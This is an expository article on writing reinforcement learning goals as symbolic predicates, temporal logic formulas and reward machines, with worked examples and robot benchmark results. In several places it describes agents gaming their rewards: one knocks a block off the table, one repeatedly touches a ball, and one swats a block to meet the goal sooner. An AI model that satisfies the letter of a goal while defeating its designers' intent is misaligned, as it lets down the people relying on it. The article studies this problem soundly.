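# Specifying reinforcement learning goals with symbolic predicates, and what such specifications leave out

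## Rewards, predicates, and the difference between what is done and how

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal called the reward. Engineers use it to train robots, game-playing systems and language models. In each case, someone has to decide what earns reward, and that decision largely determines what the program does.

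A designer can write the goal in logic by naming properties and relations of things in the world, such as one block being near another, and stating which of them should hold. A computer then works out the reward from that statement, called a specification. Such specifications define results precisely, since the block is either near the other or not. They usually don't cover how the result is achieved, such as whether a robot arm moves softly or jerkily, or whether a walking robot has a natural gait. The literature calls this manner or style. Researchers disagree about whether manner can also be written into the specification or has to come from people's examples and judgements.

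### Agents, rewards and returns

The learning program is the agent, and whatever it acts on is the environment. At each time step, the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s′, often partly by chance. For a robot arm at a table, the state might list the angle and velocity of every joint and the position, rotation and velocity of every object. An action might be a small movement of the gripper. The agent chooses actions using its policy, which assigns each state either an action or a probability for each available action. Running the policy once produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂ and so on.

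Each step also carries a reward. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, write it as R(s, a, s′), a number that depends only on the latest transition: the state before, the action, and the state after. A reward of this form is a Markov reward. Nothing that happened earlier in the run can affect it. Adding up the rewards along a trajectory gives the return:

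G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … = Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 1 at the first step and about 0.35 ten steps later. Training is a search for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over the chance events in the environment.

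Discounting can give an agent a preference for speed that nobody specified. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) works through a corridor of five cells with a reward of 1 at one end. When γ = 1, moving up and moving down from the middle cell have the same value, because the agent can still reach the goal eventually either way. When γ = 0.9, the best policy takes the shortest route.

The set-up rests on the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward. Murphy remarks that whether this is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes. "Move the block" clearly qualifies, but it is harder to say whether "move it nicely" does.

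### Objects, predicates and labels

A state is a long list of numbers, but people usually describe what they want in terms of objects and the relations between them. *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Relational Transition Models for Bilevel Planning* (Chitnis, Silver and colleagues, 2021) defines terms that connect the two. A scene contains objects, each with a type and a list of measured features. A box's features might be its pose, side length and colour. A predicate is a named property of one object (the drawer is open) or relation between several (the bowl is on the plate), and it is true or false of given objects in a given state. Applying a predicate to particular objects gives a ground atom, such as On(bowl, plate) for the predicate On.

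A goal can be a set of ground atoms that should all be true. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) defines the goals of 130 simulated robot tasks this way, joining predicates such as Open(X), TurnOff(X), On(A, B) and In(A, B) with "and". The simulation stops once all of them are true.

A short symbolic description leaves out detail. A stack of three blocks becomes On(o₁, o₂) and On(o₂, o₃), which omits geometry such as how far the top block overhangs or which way it faces. Chitnis and colleagues describe a case where this matters. A robot has to place a red block completely inside a blue region while a green block stands nearby. If the green block shifts slightly, there is no longer room for the red one. The robot's symbolic planner proposes the same one-step plan for both scenes, and the plan fails in the crowded one.

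Using predicates also requires a labelling function, a program or trained model that determines from the raw state which ground atoms are true at each step. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent on a 12-by-9 grid that must visit a coffee machine and then an office. The agent steps left onto the coffee machine, goes back right, then moves down twice to the office. The labelling function maps the agent's five positions, including the start, to the sets {}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}. The agent earns a reward of 1 when it reaches the office.

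If the agent had skipped the coffee machine, it could have made the same last move into the same cell and earned nothing. The reward therefore depends on history and is not Markov when the state consists only of the agent's position. The labelling function is little more than a look-up table on a grid, but for a physical robot it has to rely on sensors or AI models, and Parac and colleagues stress that these make mistakes.

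### Sparse and dense rewards

A reward has to specify what the agent should accomplish and guide the agent while it learns. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, think designers too often conflate these two purposes. A goal predicate serves the first purpose well. The simplest reward to compute from it is 1 when the predicate is true and 0 otherwise. This is a sparse reward, because it changes only at success. A dense reward gives an informative signal at every step. *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* (2025) has both versions for a task in which a robot arm pushes a block. The sparse reward is 1 if the block is within 0.05 units of its target, and the dense reward rises as the distance shrinks.

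The difference matters because an agent learns by comparing outcomes, and one that has never received a nonzero reward has nothing to compare. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) explains that such an agent cannot update its parameters and keeps acting at random. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) illustrate the difficulty with a toy problem in *Hindsight Experience Replay*. The state is a row of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the reward is −1 at every step until the row matches a target. Forty bits allow about a trillion rows, so an agent flipping bits at random will in practice never find the right one. A standard deep learning algorithm solved the problem only up to 13 bits.

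The usual remedy is reward shaping, which adds hints along the way. For the bits, the designer can use minus the squared distance to the target row. Shaping is harder for real tasks. Andrychowicz and colleagues mention a brick-stacking project whose cost function had five fairly complicated terms that needed careful weighting. Hints can also change the task. In Murphy's example, a soccer-playing agent given a bonus for touching the ball might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

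There is a form of shaping that avoids this danger. The designer picks a function Φ that scores how promising each state is, for instance minus the distance between two blocks, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at every step. Over a trajectory the discounted additions come to

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …

and everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), provided γ is below 1 and Φ stays bounded. What remains depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, and the best policy is still the best. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) applies this kind of shaping to real robots whose only other reward is a 0 or a 1. The guarantee has a consequence for manner, too. If the original reward ranks a soft push and a hard push equally, the shaped reward will do the same, so hints of this type can speed up learning but cannot make a robot gentler.

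Designers can also keep the sparse reward and change what the agent learns from. The method of Andrychowicz and colleagues stores each failed run a second time, with the state the agent reached recorded as the goal. With this addition, the same algorithm handled rows of up to 50 bits. On simulated pushing, sliding and lifting tasks, the method did better with sparse rewards than with shaped ones. Sparse rewards do not always need special treatment. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent that had to reach a target orientation learned more slowly from a sparse reward than from a dense one but performed equally well by the end of training.

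Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AtomicRL*, report that most reinforcement learning for vision-language-action models (networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements) uses sparse rewards, given only for success at the end of a task. When a robot completes several sub-tasks and fails at the next, the failure also lowers the estimated value of the correct actions before it. Reducing this effect was part of a method that raised success on ten long LIBERO tasks to 99.0%, from 95.4% with a standard algorithm.

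Such a percentage is the share of runs in which the goal predicates came true. If the goal is On(bowl, plate), a run in which the arm drops the bowl onto the plate counts as much as one in which it sets the bowl down carefully.

### The red block and the blue block

Suppose a robot arm stands at a table with a red block and a blue block. Its owner wants the red block next to the blue one, and wants the arm to do this gently. The nearness task comes from *The Intentional Unintentional Agent* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2017), in which a program computes rewards from predicates over coloured blocks in a simulated playroom. The requirement to be gentle is added here and is not part of the original task.

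The ground atom near(red, blue) is true when the centres of the two blocks are within a chosen distance of each other at the end of the run, so checking it requires only the final state.

Gentleness is a quality of the movement that leads to the final position. Suppose that in one run the arm eases the red block across the table and lets go. In another it swats the block, which skids over and knocks against the blue one. The blocks end up in the same positions, so near(red, blue) is true and a sparse reward is 1 in both runs. The runs differ only in how fast the arm moved, how hard it struck and how abruptly it stopped.

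Discounting breaks the tie between the two runs in favor of the swat. If γ = 0.99, and the swat earns its reward at t = 50 and the careful push at t = 200, the returns are about 0.61 and 0.13, so an agent that can swat reliably will learn to do so.

Gentleness could still be expressed mathematically. Joint velocities are often already part of the state, so a designer could define a predicate slow(arm), or subtract a penalty for force from the reward. A condition on the whole run does not necessarily describe manner, however. Jothimurugan and colleagues describe a warehouse robot that must eventually reach a target and always stay clear of obstacles. The second requirement applies at every step, but it restricts only where the robot is and leaves its style of driving open. "Gently" is hard to specify because it is unclear which measurements define it and where the thresholds lie. The owner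 may recognize a gentle push but be unable to define one, which is why some researchers regard manner as tacit knowledge.

### The views and the questions that divide them

One response is to state only the goal in symbols and leave the movement unspecified. On this view, a predicate such as near(red, blue) is still worth using because it is short, checkable and readable by anyone.

Others would have the robot learn from people how a task should be done. The owner demonstrates a gentle push or picks the better clip from each pair, and an algorithm fits a reward to this feedback. Subramani and colleagues observe that researchers often turn to reward learning when a reward is difficult to write by hand but attempts at the task are easy to evaluate. Their example is a simulated robot that learned to do backflips.

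A more optimistic view is that designers can also specify how a task is done, using formulas about measured speed, force and timing. A mixed proposal keeps words for attributes, such as "softness", but trains a model to learn what they mean. The model estimates how strongly a trajectory shows the attribute, and the owner asks for more or less of it.

These views differ on three questions. The first is whether the limit lies in logic itself or in the predicates that designers choose. No formula built only from "near" and "on" can express gentleness, but the limit may be in that vocabulary rather than in formulas generally. The second is whether an agent that meets the written goal will behave as people wanted, which the swatted block gives some reason to doubt. The third is whether, in practice, people can write the formulas correctly and a labelling function can detect the predicates reliably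 enough for a reward to depend on them.

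## The case for writing goals as predicates over objects and relations

Researchers who write goals as predicates mainly want to make it easy to give agents new tasks. In *Symbolic Planning and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Illanes, Yan and colleagues call an agent taskable when it can achieve a variety of goals and people can specify those goals simply. In their view, reinforcement learning systems typically aren't taskable, because new tasks are often hard to specify and skills don't transfer easily between tasks.

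A designer defines a small vocabulary of predicates, such as "red", "near" and "above", once and then writes each new goal as a sentence in that vocabulary. People can read the sentence, and a program can check whether it holds and turn the result into a reward.

### Building a reward from properties and relations

Cabi and colleagues simulate a playroom as a tabletop with blocks 12 cm across. The agent controls a "fist" that slides in two dimensions and can move a block only by bumping into it.

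The reward comes from two kinds of function. A property function p(o, s) equals 1 if object o has some property in state s, and 0 otherwise. A block's colour is the same in every state, so a colour function such as p_red(o) doesn't need s. A relation function b(o₁, o₂, s) equals 1 if the relation holds between two objects in state s. The "near" relation in the red-block example is b_near, with ε as its distance threshold. The playroom's other relations are far, north, east, south and west.

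The reward for "bring a red object near a blue object" combines these functions:

r(s) = Σ p_red(o₁) · p_blue(o₂) · b_near(o₁, o₂, s), summed over all pairs of objects o₁, o₂

Multiplying 0s and 1s works like "and", since the product is 1 only if every factor is 1. A pair therefore adds 1 to the reward if its first object is red, its second is blue and the two are near each other, and 0 otherwise.

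Cabi and colleagues leave ε as a parameter; this example uses 20 cm. If the blue block's centre is at (50, 70), in centimetres from one corner of the table, and the red block's is at (20, 30), the distance between them is √(30² + 40²) = 50 cm. This is more than 20 cm, so b_near = 0. Only the red block paired with the blue block passes both colour checks, so the reward is 1 · 1 · 0 = 0.

The fist then pushes the red block to (41, 58). The distance is now √(9² + 12²) = 15 cm, so b_near = 1 and the reward is 1 · 1 · 1 = 1.

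With one red block and one blue block, the sum reduces to the ground atom near(red, blue). With more blocks, it counts the red-blue pairs that are near each other. Two red blocks near the blue one would give a reward of 2, so a designer who wants no extra reward for the second has to cap the total at 1. The formula also doesn't specify which block moves, so the fist could equally push the blue block towards the red one.

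Designers build larger goals by multiplying relations. The playroom has a pad in one corner, and the reward for gathering three blocks there is

r(s) = b_near(red, pad, s) · b_near(blue, pad, s) · b_near(green, pad, s)

Predicates that return 1 or 0 are easy to combine into one goal by multiplying them, but each added condition makes the reward sparser and harder for an agent to find. Suppose the goal is to have the red, blue and green blocks on the pad. If the red and blue blocks are there but the green one is across the table, the reward is 1 · 1 · 0 = 0, the same as if no block had moved.

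### Training on many goals at once

The playroom experiments tested whether rewards that take little compute could help with this difficulty. All the rewards are short expressions about the same state, so a program can calculate dozens of them at every step. Cabi and colleagues built an agent with a separate policy for each reward. The policies share the lower layers of one neural network, and a second network estimates how good each action is for each task.

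During training the agent acts on one task, which Cabi and colleagues call the intentional task. The program also scores every step under all the other rewards, and the agent uses those scores to improve its other policies. A push that fails to bring the red block near the blue one might still leave it north of the blue one, and the policy whose goal is "north" can learn from that.

In the first experiment, the table held a red block and a blue block. The two blocks and the fist form three pairs, and each pair has six relations, which gives 18 rewards. The intentional task was to bring the blocks together. Cabi and colleagues compared an agent that received only the reward for this task with one that received the six "near" and "far" rewards and one that received all 18. The agent with 18 rewards learned the intentional task much faster. The researchers then added a green block, which got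 in the way and raised the number of pairs to six and the number of rewards to 36. Learning slowed, but agents with more rewards still learned faster.

Gathering all three blocks on the pad was the hardest task. An agent trained only on this reward never succeeded, while agents trained on 7 and 43 rewards did. When Cabi and colleagues made the sides of the arena 50% longer, the single-task agent again failed completely, but the agent trained on 43 rewards still earned some reward. When they doubled the sides, no agent learned the task.

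The extra rewards helped because the tasks were nested. An agent has to approach a block before it can bring two together, and bring two together before it can gather three. Cabi and colleagues warn that their findings on which task the agent should practise might not hold without this nesting. They also expected all control agents of the time to fail at gathering ten blocks in a larger room. A predicate vocabulary makes it easy to generate simpler tasks that lead up to a hard one, but the reward for the hard task stays sparse.

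### Learning what the words refer to

A goal language is more useful if an agent can follow sentences it never saw in training. *Programmable Agents* (Denil, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2017) tested this with a simulated robot arm on a table with four blocks. The task was to put the hand near one particular block.

Each goal is a short program, such as NEAR(HAND, AND(RED, CUBE)). The program is declarative, meaning it describes the desired state but not the steps to reach it. A second program, the verifier, has access to the true state of the simulation. It compares the distance between the hand and the red cube with a threshold and gives a reward of +1 or −1. The verifier therefore provides a reward function for each new goal.

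The agent has to work out which block the program refers to. For each property it has a detector, a small network that looks at an object's measured features and outputs a number between 0 and 1. The agent combines these numbers with versions of the logical operations that also work on fractions:

not(x) = 1 − x, and(x, y) = xy, or(x, y) = x + y − xy

Suppose the "red" detector gives a block a score of 0.9 and the "cube" detector gives it 0.8. Multiplying the scores makes the block a red cube to degree 0.72. A red ball with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.09, so it has little influence on where the arm goes. When the inputs are 0 or 1, the formulas give the same answers as ordinary logic. They are also smooth, so the training algorithm can trace a bad reward back to a faulty detector and adjust it. The detectors learn which blocks are red from the reward alone.

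Denil and colleagues left some combinations of colour and shape out of training and tested agents on them. With two colours and two shapes, a standard network learned all four combinations when it trained on all four, but it failed completely on a combination left out of training. Their own agents were sometimes unstable in training, but those that trained successfully also reached the new combinations.

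One of these agents also handled other new kinds of program. It followed programs that named only a colour or only a shape, and programs that contained "not", although "not" never appeared in training. It could also work with more or fewer than four blocks. When a program described a block as having a colour other than red, green or blue, the agent did much better than chance.

This is good evidence that descriptions of objects combine. The evidence about relations is weaker, because "near" was the only relation in the experiment and a programmer had defined it in the verifier. The agents also needed information about object boundaries and a fixed vocabulary of properties.

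### Goals as lists of relations

Some researchers describe the whole arrangement of objects with predicates and use that description as the goal. Akakzia, Colas and colleagues (2020), in *Grounding Language to Autonomously-Acquired Skills via Goal Generation*, did this for a simulated robot arm with three blocks. They chose the predicates "close" and "above" because infants show an understanding of both relations early. Each goal is a list of nine bits. Three record whether each pair of blocks is close, and six record whether each block is above each of the others, since the order of the blocks matters for "above".

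Suppose red sits on green while blue lies far away. Then close(red, green) and above(red, green) are 1 and the other seven bits are 0. Nine bits allow 512 lists, but the robot can physically reach only 35 of them. Others are impossible, such as a list that puts red above green and green above red. The agent earns its reward when the current list matches the goal list.

The agent built its own curriculum by choosing goals from the arrangements it had already come across, favouring those on which its success rate was changing, and it eventually mastered all 35. To help, the experimenters often started runs with blocks already stacked or with one in the gripper.

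Akakzia and colleagues then connected the lists to language by training a generator to produce lists that satisfy a sentence such as "get red above green". On average, about 17 final arrangements fit a given starting arrangement and sentence, so if one attempt fails, the agent can try another. The agent carried out 89% of single instructions at the first attempt and 99% within five. Because the generator turns each sentence into a set of arrangements, sentences can also be combined using "and" (arrangements in both sets), "or" (those in either set) and "not" (those outside a set). On random combinations, the agent succeeded 74% of the time at the first attempt and 94% within five. A comparison agent that went straight from sentences to movements got 76% of single instructions right and never learned to stack.

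The same researchers compared their nine-bit goals with the more usual method of giving each block target coordinates. The coordinate agent learned faster, probably because coordinates gave it a denser learning signal. It reached a 95% success rate after about 708,000 runs, against 1,238,000 for the predicate agent. But the predicate agent handled language much better, since the generator for coordinates produced no correct goals for sentences that were new to it. The predicate agent also found easier solutions, moving the blocks 26 cm less in total and finishing 13 steps sooner on average.

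The predicate agent saved effort because its goals were less specific. If "red close to green" is enough, the agent can choose whichever final position is most convenient. Akakzia and colleagues call this opportunistic and count it as a benefit. The same freedom allows a robot to swat a block into place when pushing it carefully takes longer.

Proponents of predicate goals accept that a designer has to choose new predicates for each domain, but they argue that this takes less work and less knowledge than listing every goal in advance and writing a reward function for each.

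### The link to automated planning

Predicate goals are much older than deep reinforcement learning. In automated planning, a branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions, a designer describes the world with statements that can be true or false. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the action, and effects, which are true afterwards. Illanes and colleagues define the goal as a logical formula over these statements, and any state that satisfies the formula is a goal state. One goal in their experiments, set in a grid world modelled on Minecraft, is "have a hammer and a pickaxe".

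When the goal is a set of ground atoms, as in the work of Chitnis and colleagues, atoms outside the set can be true or false. This is more flexible than the nine-bit list, which fixes the relation between every pair of blocks, even those the user doesn't care about. Akakzia and colleagues suggest, as a future improvement, goals that specify only some of the relations.

Using planning goals in reinforcement learning requires connecting their symbols to measurements. Eppe, Nguyen and Wermter (2019) do this in *From semantics to execution* by translating each predicate into target coordinates. For "block 2 is on block 1", the target for block 2 is the current position of block 1 plus the height of a block. If block 1 is at (30, 40, 42) cm and the blocks are 5 cm tall, block 2 belongs at (30, 40, 47). The predicate is true when block 2 is within a small distance of that point. The agent receives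 a reward of 0 at the target and −1 everywhere else. The same rule works for every predicate, so new predicates don't need their own reward functions.

A planner can then divide a long task into short ones. *Towards an Interpretable Hierarchical Agent Framework using Semantic Goals* (Prakash, Waytowich and colleagues, 2022) added "holding" and "in-bin" to the vocabulary. Its planner turns a goal such as a tidy desk into a list of subgoals, for example "pick up the red block" and "put the red block in the bin". A learned policy carries these out in turn. A person can read and change the list beforehand, or take over some of the subgoals.

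On eight block tasks, the agent with the planner succeeded in 90% to 100% of runs. A second agent, with predicate goals but no planner, succeeded in 80% of runs when moving two blocks apart and at most 30% on any other task. A third, with target coordinates and a dense reward, succeeded in at most 10% on any task. The predicates alone were therefore not enough. They helped mainly because a planner can use them, while it can do little with a purely numeric reward. Illanes and colleagues go further and turn the plan into a reward that tracks completed steps, which requires a form of memory.

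### Household robots in 2025 and 2026

Current robot benchmarks define success in much the same way, but on a far larger scale. BEHAVIOR-1K consists of 1,000 household activities in 50 simulated scenes with more than 10,000 objects. A robot succeeds at an activity when it satisfies goal predicates written in the benchmark's own language, BDDL (*Openpi Comet*, 2025). An annual competition uses some of these activities, 50 in 2025 and 100 in 2026. They range from turning on a radio to cooking a meal, and human operators took almost six minutes on average to demonstrate one.

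Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* that each run is scored by the fraction of its goal predicates that are true. A robot that meets three of a task's four conditions gets 0.75, where the product formula from the playroom would give 0. The average over all tasks is called the Q-score. The BEHAVIOR Challenge organisers rank entries by Q-score because, according to their *Challenge Leaderboard* (2025), partial credit allows smoother and more reliable comparisons than success or failure alone. Only whole predicates earn credit, however, so a camera that is almost attached to its tripod earns nothing for the attachment.

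Scores have risen quickly. The winner in 2025 completed 12.4% of runs in full. The second-place entry in 2026, described in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026), scored 41.2%. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), by a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, reports 45.4% on the public test scenes. For the final ranking, the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) tested a few leading entries itself on hidden scenes and used those scores instead of their public ones.

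| Entry | Tasks | Test scenes | Q-score | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner, 2025 | 50 | Hidden | 0.260 | 12.4% |
| He and colleagues, second place, 2026 | 100 | Hidden | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, 2026 | 100 | Public | 0.641 | 45.4% |
| Larchenko and colleagues, ninth place, 2026 | 100 | Public | 0.446 | 27.3% |

Half of the 2026 tasks were new and the time limit fell from 2 to 1.5 times the average human time, so the two years are not directly comparable. The results of Larchenko and colleagues, who had won in 2025, allow a closer comparison. On the 50 tasks used in both years, the Q-score of their learned policy rose from 0.260 to 0.371 despite the shorter limit.

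Comparing the Q-score with the success rate indicates how much of a task robots complete when they fail. Full successes account for 0.412 of He and colleagues' Q-score of 0.615. The remaining 0.203 comes from the 58.8% of runs that fell short, so in an average failed run about a third of the goal predicates were true. LIBERO, whose goals also consist of predicates, is much closer to solved. Larchenko and colleagues cite success rates of 94% to 96% for one recent model.

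In this competition, the predicates are used mainly to test the robots. Larchenko and colleagues, like He and colleagues, trained their robots to imitate 20,000 human demonstrations, with no reward calculated from predicates. If these robots handle objects carefully, they probably learned to do so from the people who gave the demonstrations. Predicates can still influence training. According to He and colleagues, the 2025 runner-up repeatedly trained its model on the model's own successful runs, and a run's success depends on the goal predicates.

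Larchenko and colleagues also used predicates as feedback for GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. During practice, Astra received the written goal and controlled the simulated robot by writing short programs. It saved the scene before a difficult step, attempted the step, read which goal conditions were true, and restored the scene if it needed to try again. It kept notes on what worked, but its weights did not change. It did not receive the goal feedback during the test. On 14 tasks, Astra achieved a Q-score of 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the learned policy. The team chose tasks on which the learned policy was weak, so the difference would be smaller across all 100. The result still adds to the older argument for readable goals, because a language model can now read the goal and check its own work against it.

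### What a predicate description leaves out

People who use predicates acknowledge that they lose information. Chitnis and colleagues call the predicates in robotics "often lossy", and one of their examples is HOLDING(block1), which is true whatever the block's position in the gripper. That position can matter later. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* describes a robot that drops an object and recovers it, but then cannot put it down correctly because of the angle at which it is held, even though "holding" is true.

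The predicates also leave out speed. Eppe and colleagues represent a scene with three blocks by 40 numbers, including the velocity and rotation of every block, but their predicate for "on" uses only a block's three coordinates. The nine bits used by Akakzia and colleagues similarly omit motion, although their agent observes the velocities of the gripper and the blocks.

Goals about the final state also leave out how it was reached, so some benchmarks add conditions that partly make up for this. *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a set of 20 household tasks for humanoid robots, requires the success predicate to hold for a full second, so a cup that only passes through the right place doesn't count. In tasks with plates, cups, cutlery or blocks, the run fails if an object touches the floor. If the robot falls over, the benchmark records the fall and lets the run continue. *TaskGround* (2026) distinguishes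 goal tasks, which depend only on predicates in the final state, from process tasks, which also constrain the trajectory.

Prakash and colleagues saw the effect in their own experiment. Their agent without a planner learned to move two blocks apart by knocking one off the table, which satisfied the goal but which they call undesirable. The agent with the planner gently picked up a block and set it down elsewhere. Both had the same final goal, but the planner's list included picking the block up, so the second agent had to hold it partway through the run.

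## Written goals that unfold over time

A goal about the final state can't require something to happen partway through a run, such as picking up a block before moving it. It also can't express order (touch the red block before the blue one), repetition (keep going back to both) or prohibition (never touch the edge of the table). Researchers express all three with the same kind of predicates, plus a notation for when each predicate should be true.

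### Linear temporal logic

The most common notation is linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for checking that systems behave correctly. An LTL formula is true or false of the whole sequence of labels that a labelling function produces for a trajectory. Besides "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨), LTL has four operators, which Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, define roughly as follows:

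- X φ ("next"): φ is true at the next step.
- F φ ("eventually"): φ is true now or at some later step.
- G φ ("always"): φ is true now and at every later step.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ becomes true at some point, and φ stays true until then.

Operators can be nested, and their order matters. G F near(red, blue) means the blocks are together infinitely often. F G near(red, blue) means that from some point on they stay together. An agent that keeps joining and separating the blocks forever satisfies the first formula but violates the second.

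Take the task "touch red, then blue, never the table edge" for a robot hand. Let r, b and e be true when the hand is touching the red block, the blue block and the edge. The task becomes

F(r ∧ X F b) ∧ G ¬e

The part X F b means that the hand touches blue at some later step. Joining it to r gives "touching red now, and blue later", and the outer F requires this to happen at some point in the run. G ¬e requires the hand to stay off the edge throughout.

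Writing the formula requires a choice that the English sentence leaves unclear, which is whether the hand may touch blue before red. A hand that touches blue, then red, then blue again satisfies this formula. If the first touch of blue should count as a mistake, the designer has to add ¬b U r, which means "no blue until red".

A designer could instead reward success and penalize touching the edge. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) shows why this is unreliable. In its example, the aim is to maximize the chance of reaching a goal without ever entering a bad state. One action passes through a bad state for a single step and then reaches the goal. A second action reaches the goal safely with probability 1 − p, and otherwise leaves the agent stuck in a bad state forever. Only the second action can meet the requirement, so it is the right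 choice whenever p is below 1.

Suppose γ = 0.8 and each step in a bad state carries a penalty of c. Passing through a bad state once gives a penalty of c, while getting stuck gives c(1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 5c. If the risky action gets stuck with probability p = 0.1, its expected penalty is 0.5c, and a large enough c makes the agent choose it. When p = 0.3, the expected penalty is 1.5c, so raising c pushes the agent further towards passing through, which is the wrong action. The formula ¬bad U goal favours the right action in both cases. The reward fails because it adds up visits to bad states, whereas the requirement concerns whether there has been any visit. To give the right reward, a program has to record whether the agent has visited a bad state.

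### Reward machines

A reward machine is a small device for keeping such records. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define a simple reward machine over a set of predicates P as a tuple ⟨U, u₀, T, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩:

- U is a finite set of machine states, and u₀ is the one in which every run starts.
- T is a set of terminal states, which end the run.
- δᵤ: U × 2ᴾ → U ∪ T gives the next machine state, based on the current one and the set of predicates that are now true (2ᴾ is the set of all such sets).
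- δᵣ: U × 2ᴾ → ℝ gives the reward for that step.

In the general version, each machine state supplies a whole reward function of s, a and s′ instead of a single number.

The machine for the touching task has two ordinary states, u₀ and u₁, and two terminal states, "done" and "failed". In u₀ the hand has not yet touched red. In u₁ it has touched red and still has to touch blue.

| Machine state | Predicates now true | Next machine state | Reward |
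|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | e | failed | 0 |
| u₀ | r but not e | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | neither r nor e | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ | e | failed | 0 |
| u₁ | b but not e | done | 1 |
| u₁ | neither b nor e | u₁ | 0 |

In a run of five steps with the labels {}, {b}, {r}, {}, {b}, the machine stays in u₀ for the first two steps because touching blue has no effect there. Touching red moves it to u₁, where it stays through the empty fourth label. Touching blue again moves it to "done" and gives a reward of 1.

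As in the example with the coffee and the office, the reward isn't Markov in the environment's states alone, because touching blue in the same state can earn 0 or 1 depending on what happened earlier.

The problem becomes Markov once the agent's state is the pair (s, u), where s is the environment state and u is the machine state. The labelling function L determines which predicates are true from the latest transition. The next machine state is then δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and the reward is δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)). Both depend only on the current pair, the action and the next environment state. Because u already contains everything relevant about the past, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can be applied to the pairs. The state space is larger, however. If the hand can be in 1,000 positions on the table and the machine has two non-terminal states, there are 2,000 pairs, not counting the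 terminal ones.

Reward machines can also specify repeated tasks. If the last touch on blue leads back to u₀ instead of to "done", the agent earns 1 for every round of red and blue, for as long as it avoids the edge. A machine needs only one state to represent any Markov reward.

Programs can build these machines by translating formulas from several temporal languages or by inferring the machines from recorded runs. Parac and colleagues infer them even when the labels in those runs contain errors.

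### Q-learning with a reward machine

Q-learning is a standard algorithm that estimates how good each action is. The estimate q(s, u, a) is the expected return from taking action a in the pair (s, u) and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, the algorithm moves the estimate part of the way towards what it has just observed:

q(s, u, a) ← q(s, u, a) + α[r + γ max q(s′, u′, a′) − q(s, u, a)]

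Here r is the reward, the maximum is over the next actions a′, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. If the run has ended, the term with the maximum drops out.

This works, but it uses the machine only as a memory. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that programmers write reward functions, so there is little reason to hide them from the agent. An algorithm with access to the machine can calculate what the same movement would have earned in every other machine state. These calculated rewards are exact because the machine's state does not affect how the hand and blocks move.

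In the run above, the hand touched blue at the second step, while the machine was in u₀. Suppose α = 0.5 and all estimates start at 0. The real experience leaves q(s, u₀, a) at 0, since the reward was 0. But the same movement would have completed the task in u₁, so the algorithm also raises q(s, u₁, a) from 0 to 0.5. By the time the hand first touches red, the agent's estimates already contain some information about how to reach blue.

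Toro Icarte and colleagues call this method counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM). It converges to an optimal policy if the estimates are stored in a table and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Their earlier method, QRM, uses the same idea but keeps a separate set of estimates for each machine state. The two methods are identical when the estimates are stored in a table. With neural networks, CRM is simpler to implement and performed slightly better in their experiments.

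Another method, hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM), trains a separate policy for each move between the reward machine's states and a higher-level policy that chooses among them. It often learns quickly, but it can settle on a poor solution. When the task is to take coffee to an office, the policy for getting coffee leads the agent to the nearest coffee machine, even if a slightly more distant one is much closer to the office. That policy's reward ends when the agent has the coffee, so its training doesn't account for the walk to the office.

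### Planning across the steps

An agent can make a more serious mistake of this kind when a specification offers alternatives. If it may visit either of two places first, it might learn to visit the easier one and then be unable to reach the goal from there. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues designed an algorithm called DiRL to avoid this (*Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*, 2021).

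DiRL takes specifications in SPECTRL, a small language with four constructions: "achieve b", "φ ensuring b", "φ₁; φ₂" (one after the other) and "φ₁ or φ₂". The touching task is "(achieve r; achieve b) ensuring ¬e". DiRL turns a specification into a graph. Each vertex is a set of states in which some part of the task is complete, and each edge is the subtask of getting from one vertex to another.

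DiRL then trains a policy for an edge, runs it to estimate its probability of success P, and gives the edge a weight of −log P. Adding these weights corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the path with the lowest total weight is the plan most likely to succeed. DiRL searches for this path with a version of Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for finding shortest routes.

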